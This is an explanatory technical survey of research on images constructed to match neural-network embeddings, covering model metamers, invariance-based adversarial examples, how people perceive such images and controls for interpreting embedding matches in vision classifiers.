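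## Images constructed to match an embedding, and how people see them

A search of labelled photographs can find only existing matches, but researchers can construct a match by adjusting the pixels of an image until its embedding is close to a chosen target. The finished image may still look like a photograph of something else, a few coloured dots or random noise. Several studies have therefore asked people what they see in such images.

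### Adjusting an image until its embedding matches

Let t be the target embedding and f(x) the embedding of the current image x at the chosen layer. The search tries to reduce

L(x) = ½‖f(x) − t‖²

The usual method is gradient descent. A computer works out how L responds to a small change in each pixel value, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this up to thousands of times. The list of these responses, the gradient, is

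Jᵀ(f(x) − t)

where J, the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. The pixels with the strongest influence on the mismatch therefore change the most.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its embedding is the single number 100x₁ + x₂. Image A is (0.50, 0.20), with an embedding of 50.2, and image B is (0.49, 0.90), with an embedding of 49.9. One step of gradient descent from A towards B's embedding, with a step size of 0.0001, gives about (0.497, 0.200), which has an embedding of 49.9. The new image is almost identical to A but has B's embedding. The step hardly changes the second pixel, where A and B differ most, because that pixel has little effect on the embedding.

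The target embedding t can be a class centre. If the centre is a medoid, the task is to match the embedding of a single photograph, as in most published experiments. If the centre is a mean that no image's embedding reaches, the distance stops falling before reaching zero. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) used averaged class embeddings as targets but matched only their directions.

### Photographs altered to match other photographs

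Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) introduced this kind of attack on embeddings in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. Earlier attacks had aimed to change the predicted label. Sabour and colleagues took a source photograph and a guide photograph from different classes, and altered the source until its embedding at a hidden layer was close to the guide's. Each pixel value could change by at most a fixed amount, such as 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. In experiments with CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, the altered image still looked like the source to a person, but its embedding resembled the guide's. The embeddings of altered images also looked typical of natural images.

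In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) did the same with much larger networks and no explicit limit on the pixels. Their main model was ImageBind, which places images, text and other kinds of data in one embedding space. Its image network, a vision transformer with 630 million parameters, turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers.

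The search took about 25,000 steps with a small step size and 3,000 with a large one, and both produced an altered photograph visually indistinguishable from the original. Altered photographs of a church, golf carts, a cauliflower and a strawberry all had nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy with a tench, a kind of fish. ImageBind, used unmodified as a classifier, assigned them to the same class as that photograph. Salman and colleagues also reached target embeddings from random images, and got similar results with other transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin. They report success with every image they tried, but mostly present individual examples rather than a success rate for a fixed test set.

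They used the Jacobian to examine why such small changes are enough. For a small change d to an image,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Jd

The Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so its null space has at least 149,504 dimensions. This null space describes the whole network, unlike that of a first layer, but only approximately and only near one image. Moving along random directions within it hardly changed the embedding. The embedding changed about 10,000 times as fast along the directions that gradient descent followed, which was about 100 times as fast as along random directions not restricted to the null space.

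The matching procedure therefore exploits the network's sensitivity, since a tiny change to the photograph of the church moves its embedding almost to that of the boy with the fish. The resulting pair also shows an invariance, because two very different pictures now have almost the same embedding. But the original photograph of the church had a different embedding, so the experiment does not provide a match between two unaltered photographs.

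### Nearly blank images and class centres

Gupta and colleagues start from a white image of 224 by 224 pixels. Their program picks one colour value of one pixel at random, replaces it with a random value, and keeps the change only if the image's embedding becomes more similar to the target. It makes 50,000 attempts and never edits the same value twice. The method needs only the similarity score, not the Jacobian or any access to the inside of the network. The result is a white image with a few hundred coloured dots.

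For DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, the targets were the 1,000 ImageNet class centres. To compute each centre, Gupta and colleagues scaled the embeddings of 50 validation images from the class to unit length, averaged them and scaled the average to unit length as well. For OpenCLIP, which embeds images and text in one space, the main targets were text embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, or of captions of individual photographs from the Flickr30k collection. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the target and the share of constructed images that were more similar to their own target than to any of the other 999.

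| Network and target | Blank image | Constructed image | Real images | Own target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet class names | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.267 | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.177 | 0.351 | 0.340 | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet class centres | −0.036 | 0.537 | 0.580 | 85.8% |

The DINOv3 result is the closest to a constructed match with a class centre. The median similarity was 0.637 for the constructed images and 0.610 for real ones, so a typical white image with dots was slightly closer in direction to the centre of a class, such as a dog breed, than a typical photograph of that class was. This was despite a slight advantage for the photographs, which were among the images used to form the centre. On average, the program changed about 900 of the 150,528 values in an image.

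This passes the rank rule, which is lenient in high dimensions. A cosine similarity of 0.637 is an angle of about 50 degrees. If a dotted image and a photograph are both that far from the class centre, in unrelated directions, they are about 67 degrees apart. The experiment therefore shows that, by DINOv3's similarity measure, almost blank images can be as central to a class as its own members without sharing an embedding with any of them.

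Matching individual images was harder than matching text. When Gupta and colleagues used images instead of text as targets for OpenCLIP, the intended target ranked first for only 27.8% of the constructed images on ImageNet and 41.2% on Flickr30k. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a text target can be reached from a larger region of the space. Larger versions of DINOv3 were also harder to match, with a success rate of 96.5% for the smallest of three versions and 72.5% for the largest, although a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

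The matches depended on exact pixel values. Saving 64 of the DINOv3 images as JPEG files of ordinary quality reduced their average similarity from 0.527 to −0.032, about the same as for a blank image, and the target no longer ranked first for any of them. The images also did not work on other networks. OpenCLIP ranked the target class first for 0.2% of the images made for DINOv3, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

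Gupta and colleagues also blended each dotted image with a real photograph of the target class. The similarity dropped sharply partway through the blend and recovered only when the photograph dominated. By contrast, blends of colliding images in Li and colleagues' experiments kept the target's class, because the collisions came from one convex region of a ReLU layer. The dotted images and the photographs appear to lie in separate parts of pixel space that both map to the class centre.

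### Reachable and frequent matches

A constructed match proves that at least one image lies within the achieved distance of the target, but it reveals very little about how many photographs do. In a control experiment, Gupta and colleagues made white images with the same number of edits as the successful ones, but chose the positions and values at random. With DINOv3, the target's median rank was 509 out of 1,000, as expected by chance. Images with about 900 dots can reach a class centre, but a random sample of such images would almost never include one that does.

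A failed search proves even less than a successful one, because a matching image may still exist. When Gupta and colleagues started from dense random noise instead of a white image, their program ranked the right DINOv3 centre first in only 0.1% of cases. It had succeeded for most of the same centres from a white image, so matching images existed for those centres, but the search from noise did not find them. To test whether a class centre is unreachable, researchers would need to try several starting images and methods, and even then could report only that those attempts had failed.

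### Model metamers and human recognition

The experiments so far rely mainly on the researchers' own impression that the images do not look like their targets. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an image that a computer has adjusted until it produces the same activations as a reference image at a chosen layer of a network. The adjustment usually starts from noise, so nothing in the starting image helps a person recognise the object.

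Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) summarise the visual experiments of Feather and colleagues in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*. Feather and colleagues made metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and participants chose which of 16 kinds of object each image showed. Participants could recognise some of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers resembled noise, and recognition fell almost to chance (1 in 16, or about 6%).

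The set of images that match the reference can only grow from layer to layer, because two images with exactly the same output at one layer also match at every later layer, unless a path bypasses the layer where they match. This growth would be harmless if the additional images showed the same object in another position or under different light. In the experiments, however, people could not recognise some of the matching images at all.

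Feather and colleagues also tried several changes to the networks, such as training without labels, training on pictures with altered textures, and filtering out fine detail. According to Xu and colleagues, adversarial training improved recognition of the metamers the most, though it did not close the gap completely. It may help because an adversarially trained network responds less to faint patterns, so gradient descent has to make larger changes to the image, which people can see.

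Recognition is a lenient test of similarity, because a participant who labels both a photograph and its metamer "dog" may still see that they are very different pictures. *MAME* describes an experiment that tests appearance instead, by changing a real photograph's features, as computed by an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and using each participant's answers to find the point at which the change becomes noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than to those based on late-layer features. *MAME* interprets this as worse agreement between people and the network at the early stage, whereas recognition of metamers had been worst at late layers. Both results can be right, because the *MAME* experiment measured noticeable differences and used summaries of the features that leave out their positions.

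### Metamers for several networks at once

A metamer made for one network is often as unrecognisable to other networks as it is to people. Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognise a metamer strongly predicts how well people recognise it. They concluded that each network has invariances of its own, which its task does not require.

If metamers are hard to recognise because they exploit the peculiarities of a single network, an image that matches the reference in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their program adjusts an image to match the reference in one network at a time, rotating to the next network every 10 steps, for 40,000 steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, and scored each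 metamer by how many of about 25 other networks gave it the same class as the network that generated it.

Other networks could still recognise metamers from the deepest of the three layers when these were generated with a set of four convolutional networks or a set of three adversarially trained ones. Lukas and colleagues report average recognition of 47.7% at the early layers, 54.7% at the middle layers and 41.9% at the late layers, whereas late-layer metamers in most of their previous experiments had scored below 20%. The single convolutional network used for comparison, VGG-19, was not among the four in the set, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of using several networks.

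Sets of transformers did worse. Late-layer metamers from ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard for other networks to recognise. Those from adversarially trained transformers looked very natural, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that attention across the whole image preserves its general look but loses details that convolutional networks need.

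Lukas and colleagues did not run a recognition test with human participants, and relied instead on other networks and automatic measures of image quality. This is a problem for the natural-looking images, because when an image looks clear to the researchers but most networks misclassify it, the networks' scores may no longer predict what people would answer. Testing people on these images would be more informative than adding more networks.

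### Stretch-and-Squeeze

A metamer search brings the embeddings of two images together but doesn't control how else the images differ. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method of Tausani and colleagues, can search for images that differ as much as possible. It keeps the response of one output unit, such as the score for "cup", close to its value for a reference image, while pushing the activations at an earlier stage as far from the reference as it can. The method can also do the reverse, searching for small changes with large effects.

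For 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Tausani and colleagues maximised the pixel difference between generated images and their references. The resulting images were further from their references than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The search was designed to preserve only each unit's response, and even that fell by 34% on average. These images therefore show how far an image can change while one class score stays high, but they do not match an embedding in the way that metamers do.

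When the search forced a difference in the pixels, mainly brightness and contrast changed. Forcing a difference at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and forcing one at a deep layer produced other viewpoints or several copies of the object.

Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories, this time using natural photographs as references. At all three stages, people recognised images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those from an ordinary one. The gap narrowed when the search forced differences at deeper stages, because recognition fell for the adversarially trained network's images and rose for the ordinary network's.

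This need not contradict the finding that metamers from the deep layers of ordinary networks are the hardest to recognise, because "deep" has opposite meanings in the two experiments. A deep metamer is made to match its reference at a deep layer, and can differ from it in all the earlier ones. Stretch-and-Squeeze instead makes a deep image differ from its reference at a deep layer, while preserving only a class score computed after that layer. A network whose deep activations represent things like viewpoint could therefore give unrecognisable images in the metamer test and recognisable ones with Stretch-and-Squeeze.

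Recognition also depended on the type of adversarial training. The fall with depth occurred in a network trained to resist changes of limited total size. With training against changes of limited size in each pixel, recognition stayed high or even rose with depth, but this was measured using other adversarially trained networks rather than people.

### How the search can reverse the verdict

Before 2021, studies disagreed about whether the late layers of ordinary networks have invariances like those of people. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced the disagreement to the quantity that each search had minimised, known as the loss. They use the term "identically represented inputs" for images with the same or nearly the same embedding, which includes model metamers. In their notation, a search for an image x that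 matches a target image x_t minimises

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where g gives the embedding. The first part measures the mismatch as a fraction of the target embedding's length. R(x), the regulariser, expresses any other preference about the image, and λ determines its weight.

Nanda and colleagues compared three choices of R. With R set to zero, the image only has to match the target's embedding. A "human-leaning" regulariser penalises the fine, noisy patterns that natural images rarely contain. An adversarial regulariser, which they introduced, favours images that look different from the target, as measured by LPIPS, the automatic similarity measure based on a neural network.

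An ordinary ResNet-50 produced images that looked like the starting noise when R was set to zero, and images with some of the target's colours and patterns when the human-leaning regulariser was used. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced images resembling the target in both cases, but its images looked nothing like the target with the adversarial regulariser. A researcher could therefore conclude that each network agrees or disagrees with human perception, depending on the loss.

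Nanda and colleagues also ran surveys with images made without a regulariser. In one task, participants judged whether a constructed image looked more like the target or the noise at the start of the search. The table gives the share of answers that chose the target, for networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 93.2% |
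| ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 95.5% |

Participants who guessed would choose the target half the time, so the scores near zero mean that people found the images from ordinary networks much more like noise than like the target. In a second task, participants matched constructed images to one of three possible targets. They were right 38.4% of the time for the ordinary ResNet-50, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained one. Even when the three targets were similar to each other, participants matched the adversarially trained network's images correctly 97.1% of the time.

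Adversarial training did not always have this effect. For a VGG-16 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10's small images, people chose the target only 38.8% of the time. Among the training methods that Nanda and colleagues compared, agreement with people was highest for networks with skip connections that learned without labels from adversarially altered images. These networks were typically less accurate classifiers.

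LPIPS ranked the networks in much the same order as people did, so Nanda and colleagues used it for larger comparisons. But it matched only 53.6% of the images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the target, while people matched 99.5%. It is also a questionable measure for images made with the adversarial regulariser, because the search is explicitly designed to produce a large LPIPS difference. Surveys with those images would show how much of the reported disagreement people perceive.

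Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks with images made without a regulariser, because a human-leaning regulariser restricts the search to images that already look meaningful. Stretch-and-Squeeze has a similar restriction because it generates its images with a separate network trained on natural images. Tausani and colleagues note that this strongly biases the search towards natural-looking results. Their recognition rates therefore describe the invariances found among images that such a generator can produce.

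A recognisable match is weak evidence that a network agrees with human perception, because the target image always matches its own embedding perfectly, even in a poor network. An unrecognisable match is stronger evidence of disagreement, because a single one shows that the embedding is insensitive to a difference people can see, provided the match is close. If λ is large, the regulariser can outweigh the first part of the loss, and the search may produce a stranger picture that matches less closely. The distance between the embeddings therefore has to be measured again after the search.

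## What a match shows about learned invariance

Suppose a search finds a photograph labelled "dog" whose embedding lies within the threshold of the cat centre. This match shows that the network has learned to ignore the difference between dogs and cats only if the photograph shows a dog and no cat, the centre represents cats, and training rather than the network's design removed the difference. Two photographs also differ in many ways at once, and a match does not show which of these differences the network ignores.

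### From a match to an invariance

Two images can have the same embedding because the effects of their differences cancel out. Suppose one entry of the embedding adds a score for pointed ears to a score for whiskers. The cat at the centre scores 6 for ears and 2 for whiskers, while the dog scores 3 and 5, so the entry is 8 for both. The network is invariant to the complete change from cat to dog, but changing only the ears would lower the entry from 8 to 5. To show that a network is invariant to one difference, a researcher has to change only that difference and recompute the embedding.

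The table lists other explanations for a match, with a control for each.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | People label the photograph again | They call it a cat |
| The picture shows both objects | Crop or paint out the second object | The match disappears |
| The classes overlap | People choose every label that fits | They choose both |
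| The backgrounds are alike | Replace the background and keep the object | The match disappears |
| The centre is a poor one | Use another centre, such as the medoid of other images | The match disappears |
| The architecture alone loses the information | Use an untrained network of the same design | The images are just as close there |
| The match is an accident of one training run | Train a copy from different starting weights | The copy has no such match |
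| The match is peculiar to one layer | Measure the distance at neighbouring layers | The images are far apart again at the next layer |

Controls that edit a photograph need their own control, because an unnatural-looking edit can move the embedding by itself. A researcher who pastes the dog onto a new kind of background can check for this by also pasting it onto another background of the original kind. If both edits remove the match, the change in the kind of background probably didn't cause the loss.

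### Backgrounds and other shared clues

A network can hardly use the object in an image when the background predicts the class well. Jacobsen and colleagues gave each class of handwritten digit its own type of background texture. A ResNet trained on these images classified them all correctly. When the test images paired digits and textures at random, it got 87.8% wrong, close to the 90% expected from a network that uses only the texture.

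In another version, the background stayed plain and the position of a single pixel at the left edge revealed the class. Removing that pixel from the test images raised the error rate to 73.8%, although the digits were as legible as before.

These are error rates, not measurements of embeddings, but a 3 on the texture of the 7s would probably also have an embedding near the centre for 7. Replacing the texture would show whether it caused the match. The match would still reveal a fault, because the network ignores the shape of the digit when a familiar texture is present. But it wouldn't show that the network confuses 3s with 7s under all conditions.

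Networks can also use image quality as a clue to an image's class. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on image sets in which only some classes appeared in an altered form, such as blurred or noisy. When there were very few such classes, the networks recognised altered images of them almost perfectly, apparently by using the alteration as a clue, and mostly misclassified altered images of other classes as members of those few. A blurred dog could therefore lie near the cat centre because the training set contained blurred cats but no blurred dogs. Blurring other photographs of dogs would show whether they also move towards the cat centre.

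### What training adds to the architecture

Average pooling discards the arrangement of activations whatever the network's weights are, so it causes the same kind of collision before and after training. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) notes that a first layer can discard enough to make an image unrecognisable without changing its classification. But a linear layer's weights determine which differences it discards, so an untrained network may discard just as much information as a trained one and still separate a particular dog from a particular cat.

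Distances in the two networks are not directly comparable, because an untrained network may place all images close together. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, solve this by comparing the distance between an image and its altered copy with a typical distance between different images:

invariance = (b − d) / b

Here d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of an image and its altered copy, and b is the same distance for two randomly chosen images, one of them altered. The invariance is 1 if the alteration has no effect on the embedding and 0 if the altered copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image would be. For example, d = 0.1 and b = 0.5 give an invariance of 0.8.

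They applied this measure to the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each with and without training on ImageNet. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness. It did not change their average invariance to zooming in, and it made them less invariant to rotation and shear. Adding random crops and flips to the training images made little further difference to invariance, although random crops raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%.

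Bouchacourt and colleagues attribute most of the learned invariance to variation in the training images. They looked for transformations that bring one ImageNet photograph closer to another of the same class, and found that these mostly affect appearance. Training increased invariance to the transformations that account for this variation and reduced invariance to others.

Jang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying how many classes had altered training images. When only a few did, the networks classified altered images of those classes correctly even though their internal activations were not invariant. The activations became more invariant as more classes had altered images, and the increase was about twice as large for local alterations, such as blurring, as for geometric ones, such as rotation. Correct predictions on altered images therefore do not establish that a hidden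 layer is invariant.

The alterations in both studies preserve the correct class, so training would encourage a network to ignore them because doing so helps it classify. Ignoring the difference between two classes does not help it classify, so a match between an image and the centre of a different class needs another explanation.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, compared VGG-19 with a network of the same design but random weights. For one unit at a time, they searched for a set of images that all excite the unit strongly but differ as much as possible, as measured by the activations one layer earlier. They allowed the unit's average response to fall by no more than 10%.

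All 256 units in the tested layer responded to a wider variety of images than units in the random network did. Requiring the images to differ increased the smallest distance between any two of them by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. The comparison with the random network is good evidence that training produced the invariance, but a single unit's response is much easier to preserve than a whole embedding, since the images can still excite the other 255 units differently.

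Architecture also influences which invariances training produces. Cadena and colleagues found far less invariance to the position of repeating patterns in a ResNet-50 trained on the same task. Bouchacourt and colleagues found only small differences between architectures, but they examined the last hidden layer rather than single units in earlier layers.

Retraining a network from different random starting weights can show whether a match depends on those weights. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) measured how much activations change when an image is rotated, scaled or shifted. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, internal invariance was very stable across random starting weights but changed with the dataset and the type of transformation.

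This stability applies to overall levels of invariance. Individual collisions can still differ between copies, as null vectors and metamers often do between networks, so a match that recurs in several copies is strong evidence that the design, data and training method produce it. Each copy needs its own class centre and threshold, because the entries of one copy's embedding do not correspond to those of another's.

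Distances at neighbouring layers show where the network discards a difference. When Tausani and colleagues forced images to differ from their references in the pixels, the images remained different only in the first layers. When they forced a difference at a middle or deep layer, the images differed more from their references in the later layers. If two images match at the last hidden layer, the difference between them could therefore have disappeared early in the network or only near the end.

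### Excessive invariance and cross-entropy

Jacobsen and colleagues give a formal definition of a harmful match. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image x* that differs from a reference image x and satisfies

G(x*) = G(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x)

where o is the oracle, which gives the correct class, and G is the network's output at a chosen stage. G can be a hidden embedding, the class scores or just the predicted class. An exact off-class match with a medoid satisfies the definition at a hidden layer, because the medoid belongs to a real image that can serve as x. A near match satisfies it only if G is the prediction and the two predictions agree.

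Tramèr and colleagues point out that when G is the prediction, even an ordinary misclassified image meets the definition. If a network mistakes a handwritten 8 for a 3, the 8 and any correctly recognised 3 have the same prediction but different classes.

The conclusion also depends on the reference image. The altered church photograph from Salman and colleagues is a sign of too much sensitivity when compared with the original church, but of too much invariance when compared with the boy and the fish.

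Jacobsen and colleagues used the invertible network described earlier, whose class scores come from only part of its final embedding. They could make handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs show almost any content, without changing the class scores, by replacing the rest of the embedding. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

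The same problem occurred in ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to give images from one class nearly the same 1,000 scores as an image from another class.

These experiments match class scores, not hidden embeddings. In the invertible network, the part that the original classifier ignored still contained plenty of information about the class. A second classifier trained only on that part was more accurate than the original.

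Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For each image, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If one clue already brings p to 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, so a second clue can reduce it by no more than that. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the network use the second clue, even if people would consider it essential.

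They also express this in terms of information. Let y be the label, x the image, z_s the class scores and z_n the ignored part of the final embedding. Since the network is invertible, the information that the image contains about its label divides into two terms:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information the ignored part adds once the scores are known. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits. If the background texture supplies all of this, the digit's shape adds nothing, even though the shape alone would also be enough. A classifier can then ignore the shape without losing information about the digit, as long as the texture remains reliable.

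The remedy trains a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored part, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes class information into the part that provides the scores. After this training, changing the ignored part of a digit image's representation altered the handwriting style but not the digit.

The remedy reduced the invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the test that removed the revealing pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the test with shuffled textures. Jacobsen and colleagues report larger improvements, of up to about 38 and 28 percentage points, but they compare the improved invertible network with an ordinary ResNet, so those figures include the effect of changing the architecture. An error rate of 60% is still high for handwritten digits. Jacobsen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the remedy, but it holds only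 if the ignored part contains no class information on the training data.

### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

Training can also cause excessive invariance directly, by teaching a network to ignore all small changes to an image. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Shifting the 3 sideways could change many more pixels and leave it a 3. A network that ignores every change of up to 20 pixels will miss the new 5, while one with a lower limit may still react to harmless changes. Any limit will leave at least one of these errors, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of whether the digit has changed. The same argument applies to other simple measures of distance between images.

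To test this, they altered 100 test digits to resemble nearby digits of other classes, using a program that needs no access to a neural network. One version changed as few pixels as possible. The others changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

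The program succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits when it changed few pixels, 21 under the 0.3 limit and 37 under the 0.4 limit. Altering digits by hand under the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time. People agreed almost perfectly about the ordinary digits.

The table gives the share of images on which each model agreed with people. It includes only images that the program made and in which most people saw a new digit. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed to resist small changes.

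| Model | Few pixels changed | Limit of 0.3 per pixel | Limit of 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

The ordinary network did best in every column. The adversarially trained network was meant to resist only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its results in the other two columns suggest that its excessive invariance extends beyond the changes used in training, but they are not failures of its defence. The 0.3 column is based on few images because the program rarely succeeded at that limit. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing limits, and the networks agreed with people less as the limit rose.

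They also tested a network mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The guarantee assumes that such changes never alter the correct label. On all 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, because people saw a new digit in 37 of the images. On the images altered by hand, the tested network agreed with people 12% of the time.

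Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement with people, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

For class scores, adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made it harder to find images of different classes with nearly the same scores, which fits the more recognisable metamers of such networks. The two effects are compatible because one concerns predictions under small pixel changes and the other internal values under changes of any size. A network can therefore have fewer strange collisions and still miss a small change that turns a 3 into a 5.

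In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used Tramèr and colleagues' program to create training images and concluded that the labels it assigns are often wrong. They asked ten people to label 500 of the images and used the most common answer for each. An ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% after further training on images with the program's labels, but only to 95.0% after further training with the human labels.

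Rauter and colleagues do not report how often the people and the program disagreed, so the size of the labelling problem is unclear. The fall below the 10% expected from guessing may also mean that the further training was unstable. The criticism does not undermine the original trade-off, because Tramèr and colleagues used human labels to evaluate the models. Rauter and colleagues also observed the trade-off. On the digits altered by hand, their ordinary network agreed with people 80.0% of the time and an adversarially trained one 57.9% of the time. A network trained on both kinds of altered image at once agreed with people 71.0% of the time and kept 79.0% accuracy against ordinary adversarial attacks.

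### What the final classifier ignores

In an ordinary network, the last hidden layer also has a part that the class scores ignore. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 scores from 2,048 numbers, so the null space of its final linear step has at least 1,048 dimensions. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, split each embedding into a part that affects the scores and a part in this null space:

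h = h_used + h_null, with W h = W h_used

where W contains the output weights of all classes. Deleting h_null changes the embedding but not the scores. The question is whether the deleted part contained harmless details, such as the background, or features of the class.

Yadid and colleagues fit a linear map from the network's embeddings to those of CLIP, which can be compared with text. The image score is the angle between an image's translated embeddings before and after the deletion, and measures how much the image's meaning changes overall. The attribute score is the change in the translated embedding's angle to a phrase that names the correct class, such as "an image of a jellyfish". Ideally, the image score is large and the attribute score is small, because the classifier then ignores many details but few features of the class.

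Among five networks, DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained without labels, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and ResNeXt-101 had the lowest. The ranking stayed the same when Yadid and colleagues replaced CLIP with another model. ResNet-50 lost much more class information for some classes than for others, with porcupines and sports cars among the most affected. The classes most affected in ResNet-50 were not generally the ones most affected in DinoViT, so the pattern depends on the network as well as the photographs.

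In another test, they moved embeddings of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish" using only directions that the classifier ignores, so the class scores stayed the same. They fixed the overall change in meaning at 40 degrees for every network. The angle to the jellyfish phrase changed by 5.0 degrees in DinoViT, 9.2 in BiT-ResNet, 11.2 in ResNeXt-101, 12.0 in ResNet-50 and 12.4 in EfficientNet.

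Part of DinoViT's advantage may come from the size of its last layer. In the supplement's code, its embedding has 1,024 numbers, so with 1,000 classes the null space can have as few as 24 dimensions. Deleting a null space of that size would remove about 2% of DinoViT's dimensions, while deleting ResNet-50's would remove more than half. It would also be harder to steer an embedding towards a jellyfish with so few directions available. Yadid and colleagues do not discuss this difference. Comparing networks with last layers of equal width would show how much of the ranking is due to training.

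There may also be no image that produces an embedding with its null part deleted. Yadid and colleagues use a separate image generator to illustrate the altered embeddings but base their measurements on class scores and CLIP embeddings.

For an off-class match, the same split shows which part of the remaining distance affects the classifier's output. If two images' hidden-layer embeddings differ only in the null space, the final step produces the same output for both.

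### One match, control by control

Suppose a search of the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 finds a photograph labelled "mountain bike" that lies 4.8 units from the medoid of "dog sled" (all numbers here are invented). This is below the threshold of 6, and unrelated photographs are typically 20 units apart. The photograph shows a bike on a snowy trail, and the network classifies it as a dog sled.

Five people choose every label that fits the image. All five choose "mountain bike" and none chooses "dog sled", so a wrong label or overlapping classes probably don't explain the match.

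A second object, a small dog, stands at the edge of the picture. Painting out the dog increases the distance to 5.2, which still counts as a match.

A second centre, the medoid of a separate set of dog sled photographs, is 5.5 units away, so the match does not depend on one unusual photograph.

The snow is the main reason for the match. Pasting the bike onto a dry trail increases the distance to 13, while pasting it onto a different snowy trail gives 5.4. Painting out the bike and leaving only the snow gives 5.6. Replacing the bike with a dog sled moves the embedding by 9 units on the dry trail but by only 1.9 on the snowy one, so the network responds much less to the vehicle when there is snow.

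In the untrained network, the embeddings of the photograph and the medoid image are 85% as far apart as those of unrelated photographs, compared with 24% after training. Replacing the bike with a sled moves the untrained network's embedding by about the same amount on both trails. Training therefore produced both the match and the weaker response to the vehicle on snow.

Four of five copies retrained from different starting weights have the same match. In another copy, trained with 200 extra photographs of bikes on snow, the distance is well above the threshold. The original training set probably contained so few of these photographs that snow was a reliable clue.

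Most of the difference between the two photographs disappears in the network's fourth stage. The distance between them is 80% of the typical distance at the end of the third stage, 35% at the end of the fourth and 24% after the final pooling.

The remaining difference of 4.8 units has a part of length 1.5 that affects the final classifier's class scores and a part of length about 4.6 in the classifier's null space, which does not affect them. A new linear classifier trained only on the null-space part distinguishes bikes on snow from dog sleds in 90% of new photographs. The last hidden layer therefore still contains information about the vehicle that the final linear step does not use.
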